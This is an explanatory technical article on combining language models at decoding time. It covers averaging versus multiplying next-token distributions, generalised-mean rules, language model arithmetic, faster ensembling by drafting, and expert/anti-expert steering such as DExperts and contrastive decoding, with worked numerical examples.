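# Combining Language Models at Decoding Time: Mixing Token Distributions, Compared with Weight Merging and Routing

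## How a language model chooses the next token, and where models can be combined

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. Decoding-time combination lets two or more models write one text together by combining their probabilities into a single set, picking a token from that set, and repeating this for each new token. The models don't need retraining, so a developer can steer a large model with a small one, or vary the strength of the steering between requests, by changing the arithmetic that combines the probabilities. The main alternatives are merging the parameters of several models into one model before use, and routing each request to the model that suits it best.

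In *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "decoding" to mean the procedures that turn a model's output probabilities into text. They distinguish it from prompting, which changes the model's input, and from methods that alter the model's internal activity while it runs.

### One step of generation

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to possible next words, given the words so far. The words so far are called the prefix, and they include the prompt and everything the model has generated.

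The network works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the prefix into tokens and replaces each with its index in a fixed list, the vocabulary. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but tokenizers cut other languages into smaller pieces. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. A vocabulary typically has between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand entries. Each family of models tends to have its own vocabulary, which makes models from different families harder to combine, because two models that cut a sentence at different places assign probabilities to different pieces of text.

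From the prefix the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. It can be any real number, positive or negative, and a function called softmax converts the whole list into probabilities. If z<sub>v</sub> is the logit of token v, then

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

where the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. The outcome is the next-token distribution.

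Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four tokens. The table gives each token's logit and the resulting probabilities at several values of a number called the temperature. At temperature 1, the softmax is the formula above.

| Token | Logit | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
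| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives log p(v) = z<sub>v</sub> − log Σ<sub>u</sub> exp(z<sub>u</sub>). The subtracted term is the same for every token, so logits are log-probabilities up to a shared constant, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all of them would change nothing. The logit of "All" is 0.3 higher than that of "the", and e<sup>0.3</sup> is about 1.35, which matches the ratio of their probabilities, 0.44 to 0.33, up to rounding. Similarly, adding 0.3 to one token's logit makes that token 1.35 times as likely relative to every other token. Much of steering consists of such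 additions.

The network outputs a probability distribution over all possible next tokens, and a separate decoding method has to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". It is deterministic, and its text tends to be generic and to fall into loops. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time.

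Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The program divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. As T falls towards zero, the distribution concentrates on the most likely token and sampling approaches greedy decoding. A high temperature flattens the distribution until the logits hardly affect the choice, as in the last column of the table.

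When a model samples from its full vocabulary, tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, but together this tail may hold a few percent. In Aboulalaâ's example the tail holds 3%, which makes the chance of writing 500 tokens without drawing from it less than one in a million. A single unsuitable token can derail the rest of the text, because the model then treats it as part of the prefix. Most systems therefore remove the tail before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.9, so it keeps fewer tokens when one continuation is nearly certain and more when many are plausible. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

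The decoding loop adds the chosen token to the end of the prefix and runs the network again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The prefix grows at each step, but the network's parameters stay fixed. A small change to the logits at one step can still have large effects, because a different token at step 3, for example, changes the prefix for every later step.

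### Why the probability of a text is a product

After "So long and thanks for", the token "all" has probability 0.44. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, once "all" has joined the prefix, "the" has probability 0.77. The probability of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34: out of a hundred runs, 44 continue with "all", and 77% of those 44 continue with "the". The same reasoning extends to any length. For a text y made of tokens y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>T</sub>, written in answer to a prompt x,

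$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability. The product is exact even though the tokens are not independent, because each factor is conditional on all the tokens before it. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

It also follows from the formula that sampling one token after another, at temperature 1 and with no tokens excluded, produces whole texts with exactly the probabilities the model assigns to them. Greedy decoding, however, may not find the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A, so its text has probability at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while the best text starting with B has probability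 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at each step, but it can also miss the most probable text.

Aboulalaâ adds that the most probable text is often a poor target anyway. If a continuation is right in 45% of similar contexts, a model has to write it 45% of the time, rather than every time, to reflect the language accurately.

### Where the probabilities come from

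A network computes its logits with parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Training starts with pretraining, in which developers have the model predict the next token over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters after each error. A model that has only been pretrained can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early GPT model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced a similar request about the theory of gravity.

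Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It is usually called instruction tuning when the texts are instructions paired with good responses. Preference training comes after instruction tuning. People or another model pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the training raises the probability of responses like the one picked. In the classic version, which Lambert (2025) describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training shifts the language model towards responses that score highly.

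A frozen model is one whose parameters no longer change. In decoding-time work, the base model is the frozen model whose output the other models steer, and it may well have gone through all the training just described. Textbooks also use "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained, but "pretrained base model" is a less ambiguous name for that.

Both preference training and steering raise the question of how far a distribution has moved from where it started. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

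$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of P and Q, although it is often called a distance. With the temperature-0.5 column of the table as P and the temperature-1 column as Q, it is about 0.08, and swapping them gives about 0.11 (using natural logarithms). Each term is weighted by P(v), so the sum grows large when Q gives very little probability to a token that is common under P, while tokens that P never produces add nothing. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of their divergences at each step, averaged over prefixes generated by the model used as P.

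In preference training, the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained hard against it can score highly with responses that people would not like. Developers therefore keep the language model close to a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage, by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward.

### Three places to combine models

Suppose a ticket office has two models, one trained to write polite correspondence and the other to do mathematics. A customer who bought 12 tickets at £17 each writes to say they need only 9 and asks how much the refund will be. A good reply thanks the customer and gives the correct refund, £51, but neither model can be relied on to do both.

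The office could have the mathematics model work out the sum, then paste the result into a prompt for the politeness model. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) classes this as text-level collaboration. It works even with models that outsiders can use only through a company's interface, but any mistakes in the first model's text pass into the second model's prompt, and each model's own distribution is unchanged. The methods compared below combine the models more tightly, in one of three places.

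**Models can be combined through their outputs at each step.** Both models receive the same prefix, and each computes its next-token distribution. The simplest way to combine the distributions is to average them. *MoCo* (2026), a collection of techniques for model collaboration, lists this method as "logit fusion", although the method averages probabilities. Suppose that at the first step the politeness model gives "Thank" a probability of 0.7 and gives "3", the start of "3 × 17", a probability close to 0. The mathematics model gives "Thank" 0.1 and "3" 0.5. The averages are then 0.4 for "Thank" and about 0.25 for "3". If "Thank" is drawn, it is added to both models' prefix, and the mathematics model has to continue a polite sentence that it would rarely have started.

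A few tokens later the reply reads "We will refund £". The mathematics model puts 0.9 on "51", while the politeness model spreads its probability over many amounts, with 0.2 on "51" and 0.3 on "50". The average for "51" is 0.55. Even if the mathematics model puts 0.02 on "50", the average for "50" is only 0.16. The sharper distribution largely determines this token, although nobody told the system that a calculation was coming.

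Combining the models this way requires the office to run both for every token and to see their full distributions, which a bare text interface does not provide. Plain averaging also requires a shared vocabulary. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that blend the distributions at each step from methods that take each token from a single selected model. With the second kind, the politeness model might write "We will refund £" and the mathematics model "51". The office could also replace the politeness model with a classifier that doesn't generate text, but scores how courteous each candidate continuation is and raises or lowers its probability accordingly.

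The office could instead combine the two models' weights before use. The simplest form of weight merging averages each pair of corresponding parameters. Wang, Wang and Nie (2025) note in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* that this requires models of the same architecture, since otherwise the parameters do not pair up. The result is a single model that answers the customer on its own and uses only one model's compute. It produces one set of logits after "We will refund £", and the two original models' distributions for that position are never computed. The merge fixes the balance between courtesy and arithmetic before the customer writes, so the office would have to merge again to change it for the next customer.

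**Routing** combines models by choosing which one runs. A router reads the customer's message before any model generates text, then sends the whole message to one model. Chen and colleagues describe routers that predict from the query how well each candidate would do, often weighing this against the cost of running it. Only the chosen model generates a reply, and routing needs access only to its text. But this message requires both mathematics and politeness. The mathematics model may return only "£51", while the politeness model may return a gracious letter with the wrong amount.

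The choice can also happen inside a single model. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks and a learned gate that activates a few of them for each token, so different parts of the same network may compute "Thank" and "51". These sub-networks usually don't come from separate models, but they can. Wang, Wang and Nie describe Branch-Train-Mix, a method that fine-tunes copies of one model on different subjects, turns certain layers of each copy into the sub-networks of a new model, averages the remaining parameters, and then trains a gate to choose among the sub-networks. The office could build such a model from a politeness copy and a mathematics copy. The new model would still produce one list of logits for each token, and the softmax and the draw would work as they do for any other model.

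## Averaging and multiplying token probabilities

Averaging, the rule the ticket office used, is one of two basic ways to combine next-token distributions. The other is to multiply them. In an average, each model i has a weight w<sub>i</sub>, the weights sum to one, and token v gets the probability

$$p_{\text{avg}}(v) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(v)$$

The product raises each model's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to one:

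$$p_{\text{prod}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i p_i(v)^{w_i}, \qquad Z = \sum_u \prod_i p_i(u)^{w_i}$$

Suppose two models with equal weights choose among three tokens.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

For the product, A and C each get √(0.6 × 0.1), or about 0.245, and B gets √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.3. The three values add up to 0.79, and dividing each by 0.79 gives the last row. The average ranks A and C highest because each is one model's most probable token, while the product ranks B highest even though neither model does.

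Taking logarithms of the product gives log p<sub>prod</sub>(v) = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>(v) − log Z. Since a model's logits equal its log-probabilities up to a constant, multiplying probabilities is the same as adding weighted logits and applying softmax once. This rule is also called "logit averaging", "logit mixing" or "product of experts". In the example, the mean log-probability is −1.20 for B and −1.41 for A, a difference of 0.20, so B is about 1.22 times as likely as A.

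The weights in a product don't have to sum to one. If both weights are 1, the raw products are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, and B's probability rises to 0.43 after normalization. Sampling from the equal-weight product at temperature 0.5 gives the same result, so raising the total weight sharpens the distribution just as lowering the temperature does.

Averaging and multiplying differ most when one model gives a token almost no probability. Multiplying then all but excludes the token, however much the other models favour it (the veto effect). In the ticket office's reply, the politeness model gave "3" a probability close to 0, but the average was still about 0.25, so roughly one reply in four would open with a bare sum. If the politeness model's probability for "3" was 0.0001, multiplying makes "Thank" 37 times as likely as "3", compared with 1.6 times under averaging.

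Averaging keeps a token's probability at or above any one model's weight times the probability that model gives it. This preserves a token that only one model rates as likely, whether the token is correct or bad. Multiplying lets any one model nearly rule out a token, good or bad, by giving it a very low probability. If the politeness model had given "51" a probability of 0.0001, the product would have nearly ruled out the correct refund. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, but top-k and top-p sampling set the tokens they exclude to zero, so applying them to each model before multiplying lets one model rule out a token completely.

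### A family that contains both rules

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, place the two rules in a single family, the generalised means:

$$\Phi(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\left(\sum_k w_k\, p_k(v)^{\tau}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Setting τ to 1 gives the average, and letting τ approach 0 gives the product. At the extremes of τ, the rule takes the smallest or largest probability that any model gives the token, then rescales. Chan and colleagues define the family for whole texts, but the formula also applies to a next-token distribution. The table shows six members of the family applied to the example above.

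| Rule | τ | A | B | C | Divergence minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | log max(Φ/p) |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 | Σ (Φ − p)²/p |
| Product | 0 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | Σ Φ log(Φ/p) |
| Average | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Σ p log(p/Φ) |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 | Σ (p − Φ)²/Φ |
| Maximum | +∞ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | log max(p/Φ) |

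The last column gives the measure of closeness for which each rule produces the distribution Φ closest overall to all the models' distributions. Chan and colleagues prove that each rule in the family is the unique best choice for one such measure. Each rule minimises the weighted sum of the divergences between Φ and the models' distributions, except the minimum and maximum rules, which minimise the largest divergence.

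The product and the average both minimise a KL divergence, but in opposite directions. For the product, the weighted sum is

$$\sum_k w_k D(\Phi \,\|\, p_k) = \sum_v \Phi(v) \log \frac{\Phi(v)}{\prod_k p_k(v)^{w_k}} = D(\Phi \,\|\, p_{\text{prod}}) - \log Z$$

Z doesn't depend on Φ, so the best Φ is the product, which brings the remaining divergence to zero. The order of the two distributions in the divergence also explains why one model can veto a token. To keep D(Φ‖p<sub>k</sub>) small for every model, Φ must give very little probability to any token that any model almost rules out. To keep D(p<sub>k</sub>‖Φ) small, Φ must give enough probability to every model's common tokens, and the average does this best.

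The whole family of rules divides the same way. When τ is at or below 0, a token can be chosen only if every model gives it some probability, and Chan and colleagues call these rules consensus-seeking. When τ is above 0, some probability from one model is enough, and they call these rules coverage-seeking.

### Language model arithmetic

*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) had already used the optimisation view of the product to build a notation for steering. A user writes a formula such as M<sub>child</sub> − 0.6 M<sub>adult</sub>, where both terms are the same model, prompted to write like a child in the first and like an adult in the second. The formula stands for the distribution that minimises the weighted sum of KL divergences to its terms. A negative weight pushes the distribution away from that term, and the problem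 still has a solution as long as the weights sum to more than zero.

The solution adds up the weighted log-probabilities, divides by the total weight and applies softmax. In the example the total weight is 0.4, so the division increases the child model's weight from 1 to 2.5 and changes the adult model's from −0.6 to −1.5.

Dekoninck and colleagues also let the weights differ from token to token to avoid the veto. When logits are added, a token that one model gives almost no probability stays unlikely unless the other model's weight is very high. Their union operator instead uses, for each token, only the model that gives it the higher probability. The result is proportional to the larger of the two probabilities, which is the maximum rule in the table above. As an example, they combined Llama-2-Chat-13b prompted to answer as a human with the same model prompted to answer as an alien, and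 asked what a UFO is. Adding the logits gave a mostly human answer, while the union gave an alien's attempt to pass as human.

The union can also limit which tokens a subtraction affects. The formula M − 0.96 union(M<sub>toxic</sub>, M) lowers only the tokens that become more likely when the model is prompted to be toxic, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged. Dekoninck and colleagues had models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum. With Llama-2-13b, the average toxicity score of the replies fell from 0.288 to 0.201. An earlier method that subtracts the toxic logits from every token reached 0.208, but its text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 12.7 against 11.1 for the union. Perplexity is lower when the original model gives the text more probability.

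They also varied the weights of several attributes, such as happiness and formality, over 1,000 tasks. For most attributes, the strength that classifiers measured in the text rose almost linearly with the attribute's share of the total weight. Perplexity stayed at or below 6.2, compared with 4.8 for prompting alone. These are averages over many outputs, so any single reply may not be happy or formal.

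### Drawing from an average without running every model

Running every model for every token is slow. In Chan and colleagues' implementation, Llama-3.1-8B took 0.33 seconds for one task with a single prompt and 1.93 seconds when they combined its distributions under two prompts at each step.

Sampling from an average doesn't require running every model at each step. In *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026), Fu, Jiang and colleagues pick one model at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the weights, and run only that model. The chance of writing token v is the chance of picking model i times the chance that model i writes v, summed over the models, which is p<sub>avg</sub>(v). In the three-token example, a coin toss picks the model. Token A comes from model 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 and from model 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.35 in total.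 Since picking a model at random gives the same next-token probabilities as averaging after every prefix, it also gives whole texts the same probabilities.

A language model stores intermediate results for the prefix so that it doesn't have to process the whole prefix again for each new token, but a model that has not been picked for several steps lacks these results for the latest tokens. Fu and colleagues wait until that model is picked again, then process all its missing tokens in one pass. This takes about as long as generating one token, because most of the time is spent reading the model's parameters from memory. Their method ran 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as conventional averaging. Running the models in parallel on separate devices helped much less, because the devices had to communicate at every token.

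The project page for *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* reports accuracies for conventional averaging and the one-model method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the general model Qwen-3B scored 79.8% alone and the smaller Qwen-Math-1.5B scored 79.4%. Conventional averaging of the two reached 83.1%, and the one-model method reached 83.0%. Across all tests on four benchmarks, the two procedures differed by at most 1.4 percentage points, and neither was consistently more accurate.

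This shortcut cannot work for a product. Both models in the example give B a probability of 0.30, so picking between them yields B 30% of the time, whatever the weights, while the product gives B a probability of 0.38. Computing that value requires both models' probabilities for every token, because of the rescaling by Z.

Drafting can still speed up a product. One model writes several tokens ahead, and the other models then score them all in a single pass, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. Let q(v) be the drafting model's probability for a token v, and r(v) the combined probability. The program keeps the token with probability r(v)/q(v), or always if r(v) is larger than q(v). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens where r exceeds q, in proportion to the excess, so the final text follows r exactly.

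*Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to several rules. It made averages 1.34 to 1.85 times as fast and contrastive decoding, which subtracts a small model's logits from a large one's, 1.11 to 2.23 times as fast. The paper proves that for averages, the share of accepted tokens is at least the drafting model's weight, because r(v) can't fall below that weight times q(v). The proof doesn't extend to products, where a very low probability from another model can push r(v) far below q(v). Dekoninck and colleagues used a similar method for formulas with four terms and cut the number of model runs per token from 4 to at most 1.44. However, all the terms were prompted versions of one model with modest weights in the formula, and they found that larger weights led to more rejections.

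### Which rule gives better results?

Chan and colleagues (2026) find that multiplying token probabilities works better than averaging them, while Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, find the opposite.

Chan and colleagues mainly combined one model's distributions under two prompts. They used three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, and gave both prompts equal weight. They combined the probabilities of whole texts, approximating the result with sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method. They measured expected accuracy, the probability that a text drawn from the combined distribution is correct. The table gives the mean expected accuracy over the three models, in per cent, calculated from Chan and colleagues' results. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects.

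| Task | Better prompt alone | Mean of the two prompts | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 25.6 | 23.8 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 24.8 | 23.5 |
| Writing database queries | 42.6 | 41.0 | 44.9 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 40.8 |
| Writing structured data (JSON) | 89.9 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| GSM8K | 57.9 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 62.8 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | 69.6 | 66.6 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 64.0 |

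The product beat the average in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and tied in the other. It beat the better of the two prompts used alone in only 8 of the 15, and on MMLU it lost to the better prompt with all three models. The large gap on GSM8K comes mostly from Phi-4, which scored 15.4% and 5.3% with the separate prompts, 33.1% with the product and 3.9% with the average.

Lotfi and colleagues combined ten specialised versions of the small model Phi-2 and measured their test loss on 256 tasks. The loss is the negative log-probability that the combination gives to the correct text, so lower is better. Averaging the probabilities with equal weights gave a loss of 0.990. Averaging the logits gave a higher loss, which they report only as a bar in a chart.

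The choice of metric may explain this. If a system averages the probabilities of whole texts, the probability of a correct text is the weighted mean of the probabilities the models give it. As Chan and colleagues point out, the average therefore can't have a higher expected accuracy than its best member. In the table, the average stays within about two points of the mean of the two prompts. A product can be more accurate than any of its members because it concentrates on texts that are likely under both prompts.

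The ceiling applies only to whole texts, however. Fu and colleagues averaged token by token and scored 83.1% on GSM8K, higher than either model alone. They also kept only the top few tokens at each step, which may account for some of the gain. So the metric explains why averages do poorly in Chan and colleagues' main experiment, but it doesn't imply that they will always do poorly on accuracy.

Either the average or the product can have the lower loss. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines five forecasts from repeated runs of one system, notes that an average of probabilities never has a worse log score than the mean of its members' scores. The paper adds that this proof doesn't cover logit averaging, but a different argument gives the same guarantee for the log score: the product's loss on token v is the weighted mean of the models' losses plus log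 Z, and Z is never above 1 because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. In the three-token example, the average has the lower loss if A is correct (1.05 against 1.17), and the product has the lower loss if B is correct (0.97 against 1.20).

The result therefore depends on how often some model gives the correct token a probability near zero, and poorly matched models matter because they can do this. Lotfi and colleagues combined ten models, each specialised in one group of tasks, and scored the combination on all 256 tasks, so most of the models were outside their speciality on any given task. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and a well-matched model gives the correct one 0.9 while a poorly matched one gives it 0.0001. The average has a loss of 0.80 and the product 3.54. When one model's near-zero probability suppresses a correct answer, expected accuracy falls by at most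 that one answer, but the loss has no upper limit, so a few such tokens can outweigh many small gains.

Poor matching alone doesn't seem to make the average beat the product. On sorting words, Qwen's two prompts scored 13.6% and 4.5%, but the product still scored 15.8%, compared with 9.6% for the average. Outside language generation, *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined classifiers that used different kinds of input. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy for every number of classifiers. Averaging raw probabilities gave the lowest, though adjusting each classifier's temperature on validation data before averaging closed part of the gap.

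A loss-like metric doesn't seem to explain the conflict by itself either. The runs in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* came from the same system, so they were well matched, and neither kind of averaging was consistently better. The most likely explanation is that the two causes work together, with poorly matched models producing harmful vetoes that a loss metric penalizes heavily. Measuring both accuracy and loss on the same combinations would test this directly, but neither Chan and colleagues nor Lotfi and colleagues did so.

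The studies also differ in what they combine. Lotfi and colleagues combine next-token distributions, as most working systems do. The product's advantage in the table may come partly from combining distributions over whole texts instead. When Chan and colleagues combined Phi-4's distributions under the two prompts token by token on the word-sorting task, the product scored 26.2% and the average 26.0%. With whole texts, the product scored 28.5% and the average 27.3%.

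Multiplying is the better first choice when each model is competent at the task and the answer has to be right as a whole. Chan and colleagues found that it helped most on problems that both prompts solved some of the time, and did little where one prompt succeeded and the other failed. Averaging is safer when some of the models may not be competent at the task. The evidence for multiplying comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, so it may not apply to open-ended writing or to much larger models.

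### Mixing only the largest logits

A distribution over the full vocabulary is a lot of data to send between machines at every step. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) send only each model's 16 largest logits. They want to predict how well large models will do on a benchmark from the results of small ones, which may score close to zero. To get usable scores, they help each small model by adding H times the logits of a stronger teacher model, which has the solution in its prompt.

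The program mixes the logits of every token in either model's top 16 and excludes all other tokens. If a token is missing from one model's list, it receives the smallest logit on that list. This limits the veto only loosely, because the smallest logit can be far below the largest. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gap was 14.0, which makes the 16th-ranked token about a million times less likely than the top one.

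van Adrichem and colleagues also ran into a problem with the scale of the logits. A model with a sharp distribution has large differences between its logits, so it counts for more in the sum than a model with a flat distribution, even at equal weights. In the Qwen2.5 family the gap grew from 14.0 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 20.9 for the 7-billion-parameter one. At H = 1, when the two models' top tokens differed, the teacher's token came out on top 51% of the time with the smaller model but only 37% of the time with the larger one. The smaller models were therefore getting more help, and at some settings they scored higher than the larger ones.

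To fix this, they rescale the teacher's logits at each step so that its 16 largest logits have the same standard deviation as the other model's. Accuracy then mostly rose with model size again, and the error in predicting the score of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 6.4 to 4.8 percentage points. They devised the fix after seeing the problem and tested it only on competition mathematics. Rescaling also discards information, since a sharp distribution may mean that the model's answer is right, as when the ticket office's mathematics model put 0.9 on "51".

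## Steering a model with the difference between two others

Negative weights, as in Dekoninck and colleagues' child-and-adult formula, are also the basis of the best-known steering scheme, which corrects a base model with two others that can be much smaller. The expert has the property the developer wants, such as politeness, and the anti-expert lacks it or has the opposite one. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, introduced the scheme in this form. At each step the program subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a steering strength α, and adds the result to the base model's logits:

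$$z(v) = z_{\text{base}}(v) + \alpha\,\bigl(z^{+}(v) - z^{-}(v)\bigr)$$

Softmax turns this sum into a product of probabilities:

$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{base}}(v)\left(\frac{p^{+}(v)}{p^{-}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The two small models affect the base model's output only through the ratio of their probabilities for each token. If both give a token low probability, the ratio can still be close to 1, which leaves the base model's score for that token almost unchanged. Weaknesses that the small models share, such as clumsy grammar or missing facts, therefore tend to cancel.

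The table applies the formula to three tokens.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expert | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Anti-expert | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expert / anti-expert | 0.33 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Result at α = 1 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Result at α = 2 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

At α = 1, multiplying the base probabilities by the ratios gives 0.167, 0.75 and 0.30. Dividing these by their sum, 1.217, gives the first row of results. At α = 2, each ratio is squared, so B's becomes 6.25 and C's becomes 2.25. C's probability falls relative to B's, even though the expert favours C more than the anti-expert does. As α grows further, the probability of the token with the highest ratio approaches 1.

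A starts as the most likely token and ends as the least likely. Changing the temperature could not do this, because it does not change the order of the tokens. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) use this property of logit mixing to solve some reasoning problems on which repeated sampling fails, in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*.

### The plausibility cut-off

Dividing by a tiny probability can force an unlikely token into the output, the reverse of the veto effect. Suppose a fourth token, D, has a probability of 0.0001 under the base model, 0.01 under the expert and 0.00001 under the anti-expert. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1,000, so D gets 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 before rescaling, which is about 8% of the total. At α = 2 the ratio is squared to a million and D gets 98%. Small models also estimate the probabilities of such rare tokens poorly, so the ratio may be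 mostly noise.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case in which subtracting a small model's log-probabilities from a large one's ranked the nonsensical token "NetMessage" above every other token at that position. The large model gave it a probability of 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup> and the small one gave it 8 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, a ratio of almost 40,000.

Their remedy is a plausibility cut-off. The program keeps only the tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the top token's probability. In the four-token example, the base model's top token has 0.5, so the threshold is 0.05 and only D is removed. The threshold rises with the model's confidence. If the base model puts 0.99 on one token, no other token can reach the threshold of 0.099, so steering has no effect at that step.

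The adaptive cut-off also protects tokens that are easy to predict. In Li and colleagues' example, the tokenizer splits "unicorn" in two, and both models give the second piece a probability of about 0.99 after the first. The ratio of these probabilities is close to 1, so ranking tokens by the ratio alone would place many worse continuations above the correct piece. The cut-off removes every option except the correct piece.

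When Li and colleagues removed the cut-off, the output's score on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human text, dropped from 0.92 to 0.01. Liu and colleagues had used a similar safeguard, applying top-k or top-p filtering to the base model before adding the other models' logits. Both safeguards also block wanted tokens to which the base model assigns very low probability.

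### Steering away from toxicity and towards a sentiment

Liu and colleagues first used the formula to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and another on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. The steered model continued 10,000 harmless prompts, 25 times each, with α = 2. The table shows the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 continuations as toxic, though researchers dispute such scores. Perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model is the measure of fluency, and lower is better.

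| System | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Steering with the anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Steering with a large pair | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| Steering with a small pair | 11.8% | 38.2 |

The non-toxic expert on its own is barely less toxic than GPT-2, but it greatly improves the steering. Both models in the pair were trained on the same kind of online comments, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the comment style and leaves the difference in toxicity. Without the expert, the formula also penalises everything else typical of comments, which probably explains the poor fluency.

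Human raters saw a more modest effect. The share of comparisons in which they judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's was 10 percentage points higher than the share in which they judged it more toxic, and they found the two about equally fluent. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning, the pair matched the best earlier method that Liu and colleagues tested. On GPT-3 Ada, it cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%, although OpenAI's interface revealed only the 100 most likely tokens.

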